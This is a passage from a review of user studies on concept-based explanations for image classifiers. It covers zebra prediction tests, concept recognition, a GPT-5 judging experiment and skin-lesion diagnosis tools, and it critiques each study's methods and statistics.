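Few researchers have tested whether concept explanations help people understand a network. In the studies so far, participants predicted a network's output, matched a highlighted concept to example pictures, or rated how sensible an explanation looked. An explanation can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Predicting what a network will answer

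Schrouff and colleagues tested Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) on 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Each participant looked at 40 images and said whether they would label each one "zebra" and whether they expected an Inception network trained on ImageNet to do so. The team picked the images from the internet by hand and included many hard cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

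Everyone received the network's list of 1,000 classes, some training images of zebras and three sample predictions. They also knew that the network had correctly classified 92% of a set of zebra photographs. The explanations differed by group:

- 27 people saw no explanation.
- 28 people saw class-level scores. These were plots of the ICS scores of many zebra photographs for six concepts, including "animal", "striped" and "savannah", with a short text explaining that the network relied mostly on animals and stripes.
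- 23 people saw the same plots and also the six ICS scores of the image in question, next to the scores of random concepts.

The images had no official labels, so the researchers treated the participants' answer as correct when at least 80% of them agreed, and classed the other images as difficult. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's answer.

| Images | No explanation | Class-level scores | Class-level and single-example scores |
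|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 19 that the network classified correctly | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 11 that it misclassified | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 10 difficult ones | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Participants got about five more of the 40 images right with the single-example scores than with no explanation. Class-level scores alone did not help and may have slightly reduced accuracy. One of the totals, 0.69, is higher than all three of the figures it should average. Recalculating the totals from the breakdown gives 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78, which leads to the same conclusion.

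The gain was only 0.06 on the network's mistakes and was not statistically significant. This is a serious limitation, because people often want an explanation when they suspect a mistake. Some participants also doubted that the six concepts covered everything the network used, and wondered whether scores near zero meant that it would not answer "zebra".

Their second doubt concerns a design weakness. ICS measures part of a change in the "zebra" probability, so the displayed scores depended on the output that participants had to predict. If that probability stays near zero from the baseline to the image, its slope is near zero too, and so is every concept's score. This happened with the zebra–donkey cross, which the network did not classify as a zebra. The researchers had also told participants that positive scores made "zebra" more likely and negative scores made it less likely. A participant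 could therefore do well by checking whether any score stood out, without thinking about which concept it belonged to.

A fourth group could have seen the same scores with the concept names removed. If that group had also reached 0.82, the names would have added nothing. Alternatively, participants could have seen explanations for some images and then predicted the network's answers for new images without scores.

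Participants who saw single-example scores also agreed more with each other about what the network would answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.60 in their group, compared with 0.35 for people with no explanation and 0.28 for people with class-level scores. Agreement about participants' own labels for the images was similar in all three groups, so the scores changed what people expected of the network, not how they saw the images. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that these participants understood the network more similarly, but people who follow the same scores will agree whether or not they understand the network.

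No group received single-example scores alone, so it is unclear from the study whether the class-level plots contributed to the improvement. Some participants said they combined the two, giving more weight to an image's score for "animal" than to its score for "color" because "animal" mattered more for the class. It is also unclear whether class-level scores are useful in general because, as Schrouff and colleagues point out, the task was about individual images, many of them unusual. The class-level plots also showed ICS, so the study did not test TCAV scores.

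### Recognising a concept

Elisha and colleagues tested whether people can tell what a given concept is. They showed 58 participants an image with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by its ten most typical examples. Participants chose the candidate they thought matched the highlighted concept, or, if unsure, up to three candidates or none. They also marked the candidates they recognised and described each in one or two words.

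All participants judged concepts from *ConEx* and from ACE and MCD, which discover unnamed concepts. The researchers converted the participants' descriptions of the concepts into word vectors and measured their similarity. Ideally, different people describe the same concept in similar words and different concepts in different words.

| Measure | *ConEx* | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72% | 58% | 34% |
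| Concepts that participants recognised | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

*ConEx* did best on every measure, but the matching scores are hard to compare with chance. One random choice would be right 20% of the time, and three would include the right answer 60% of the time. How 72% compares with chance therefore depends on how many people chose more than one candidate and how the researchers scored their answers.

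More importantly, participants never guessed what the network would answer, and the correct match was the same whether or not the network used the concept. *ConEx* also has an advantage because its concepts start as phrases such as "floppy ears". People should recognise floppy ears in the example pictures even if the classifier ignores ears. If a network relies on a pattern that nobody has a word for, a faithful explanation would probably score badly on this test.

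Elisha and colleagues also asked the participants to rate the concept lists that *ConEx* produced for ten classes. On a ten-point scale, the lists averaged 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they matched the class. The study included no lists from other methods for comparison. The high rating for matching the class is unsurprising, since GPT-4o had listed what is typical of each class. A list that included a background shortcut might get a lower rating but would be more useful to someone looking for errors.

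### A language model as the judge

De Santis and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 in place of human participants. They took two networks from their letter-tag experiment, one that relied on the objects and one on the tags. For 60 images of cucumbers and taxis, GPT-5 judged from an explanation whether the object or the tag had mattered more to each network. It could also answer that it could not tell, which counted as wrong.

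| | *Visual-TCAV* | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for cucumbers | 97% | 60% | 52% |
| Correct for taxis | 100% | 83% | 80% |
| Correct overall | 98% | 72% | 66% |
| Unable to tell | 1% | 15% | 0% |

Some of the gap between *Visual-TCAV* and Grad-CAM comes from the scoring rule. When GPT-5 did choose an answer from a Grad-CAM map, it was right 84% of the time.

A bigger problem is that GPT-5 received much more information with *Visual-TCAV*. It got separate explanations for the object and the tag, each with a concept map, example pictures and the concept's contribution to each class. With each of the other two methods, it got a single heatmap with no numbers. With *Visual-TCAV*, it could answer by picking the larger of two numbers, so the 98% mostly confirms that the contributions were in the right order, which the letter-tag experiment had already shown. The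 comparison would be fairer if it also gave GPT-5 the amount of each heatmap's brightness that fell on the object and on the tag.

The test illustrates how concept contributions save people from having to work out a ranking from a blurred heatmap. But it cannot show how people would read these explanations. The earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which had human participants, is stronger evidence that people struggle with heatmaps alone.

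### Faces, an ox and a church

Researchers often support their methods with explanations of a few chosen images. These cases can reveal an error nobody had thought to look for, but they can't show how common it is.

Lucieri and colleagues examined maps for a network that classified celebrity faces as male or female with 98.6% accuracy. They had no ground-truth masks, so they judged the maps by eye. The maps marked beards in general as "sideburns" and rarely distinguished goatees from moustaches. Yet the concept classifiers for facial hair all had accuracies above 80%, so the accuracies did not reveal that the labels were too specific.

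The concept classifier for "bald" often classified people in hats as bald. The vector may represent a lack of visible hair, which would fit both hats and bald heads. An analyst could test this by computing "bald" scores for many photographs of people in hats and people with shaved heads. Without the maps, the analyst might not have thought to run that test.

De Santis and colleagues use *Visual-TCAV* to explain why a network classified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian. The method attributed more than half of the evidence for "dalmatian" to the concept "spotted", and they suggest that the network may rely too heavily on spots. This is plausible, but contributions can overlap, so other concepts might also have received more than half.

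A large contribution from "spotted" to "dalmatian" also does not explain why the network predicted that class rather than "ox", unless "spotted" contributed less to "ox". In another of their examples, a photograph of a church interior, "arches" contributed about as much to "vault" and "altar" as to "church", so the arches cannot explain why the network predicted "church" over those classes. For the ox, a more direct test would be to paint over the spots and see whether the prediction changed.

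Two methods sometimes produce different explanations for the same photograph. For a picture of a bear, *Visual-TCAV* gave "fur" a high contribution, while Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the head and feet. Both explanations look reasonable, and only an experiment on the network, such as changing the texture of the fur in the picture, could show which is more accurate.

### Skin lesions

Dermatologists diagnose melanoma partly from established, named features, such as irregular streaks or a bluish-white veil over the lesion. These features are natural candidates for CAVs. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) made CAVs for them in an existing network and computed TCAV scores. Features that doctors associate with melanoma had a positive influence on the "melanoma" output, while features of harmless moles had a negative influence.

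This agreement with medical knowledge is encouraging, but the features are correlated with melanoma in the example images. That correlation could produce high TCAV scores even if the network did not use the features, as happened with colour in the bars experiment. Making the vector for "irregular streaks" from melanomas with and without streaks would reduce the problem.

*ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to single images. The system suggests a diagnosis, lists the features it detects and shows a concept map for each. It makes each map by covering parts of the image with a blurred patch that fades out at the edges, instead of a black one.

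*ExAID* also writes a sentence that describes the evidence for each feature as moderate or strong. If a feature's conceptual sensitivity for the predicted class is negative, the sentence lists it after the word "despite". In one case, the network wrongly classified a lesion as a harmless mole, and the sentence listed streaks, irregular dots and a bluish-white veil after "despite". A doctor who read this would have good reason to check the diagnosis.

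The word "despite" can also mislead because it depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, not on how much the feature contributed. A feature with almost no effect can therefore appear as a warning next to one with a large effect. The researchers acknowledge that the text leaves out the size of the influence and suggest adding a more robust measure. ICS would be one candidate for this measure.

The text also depends on detecting the features correctly. The F1 scores for five features ranged from 59% to 79% on test images from the same collections as the training images, and from 50% to 57% on two other collections. The researchers concluded that detection had failed on one of these two. They blame image artifacts and differences in how experts annotated the collections.

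The concept maps usually highlighted slightly different regions from those experts had marked. Lucieri and colleagues argue that many of the highlighted regions could plausibly show the feature. They may be right, because these features lack the clear outline of a ruler or a band-aid, and dermatologists often disagree about them. But it is easy to find a region plausible after a map has highlighted it. The researchers also set each map's threshold by hand to suit the size of the marked region, which is impossible for a new patient. A fairer test would have several dermatologists mark the features without seeing the maps, then check whether the maps match the doctors' markings about as well as those markings match each other.

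### Evidence from clinicians

The German research centre DFKI develops *ExAID* with support from two university dermatology departments. However, the 2022 evaluation did not include a test with doctors, and no trial of CAV-based concept maps with clinicians seems to have been published since.

The closest evidence comes from a system that also marks dermoscopic features but learned them from expert-annotated images. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a three-phase study of this system with 116 clinicians. The explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system but did not make the diagnoses more accurate, which shows that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. The higher confidence is not clearly an improvement, because the clinicians may also have become more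 confident when they were wrong.

Results from other areas of medicine are somewhat more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers six studies of concept-based explanations, a category that includes any explanation based on clinical features. In the largest, with 46 participants at six hospitals, clinicians found the explanations useful in 75% of cases.

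The review also compares studies of prostate scans. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mostly because the maps marked the wrong places. In another study of ten radiologists, heatmaps did not help them detect lesions. In a third, seven radiologists graded scans more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters, but the groups were small and the study designs differed, so the better result in the third study could have other causes.

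A trial of CAV-based maps could have doctors diagnose the same lesions twice, several weeks apart, once with only the network's prediction and once with the explanation as well. Half of the doctors would start with the explanation, so that practice would not favour either version. The researchers should count separately how often doctors catch the network's mistakes and how often they wrongly reject a correct prediction, because an explanation that uses "despite" to mention evidence against the prediction could increase both.
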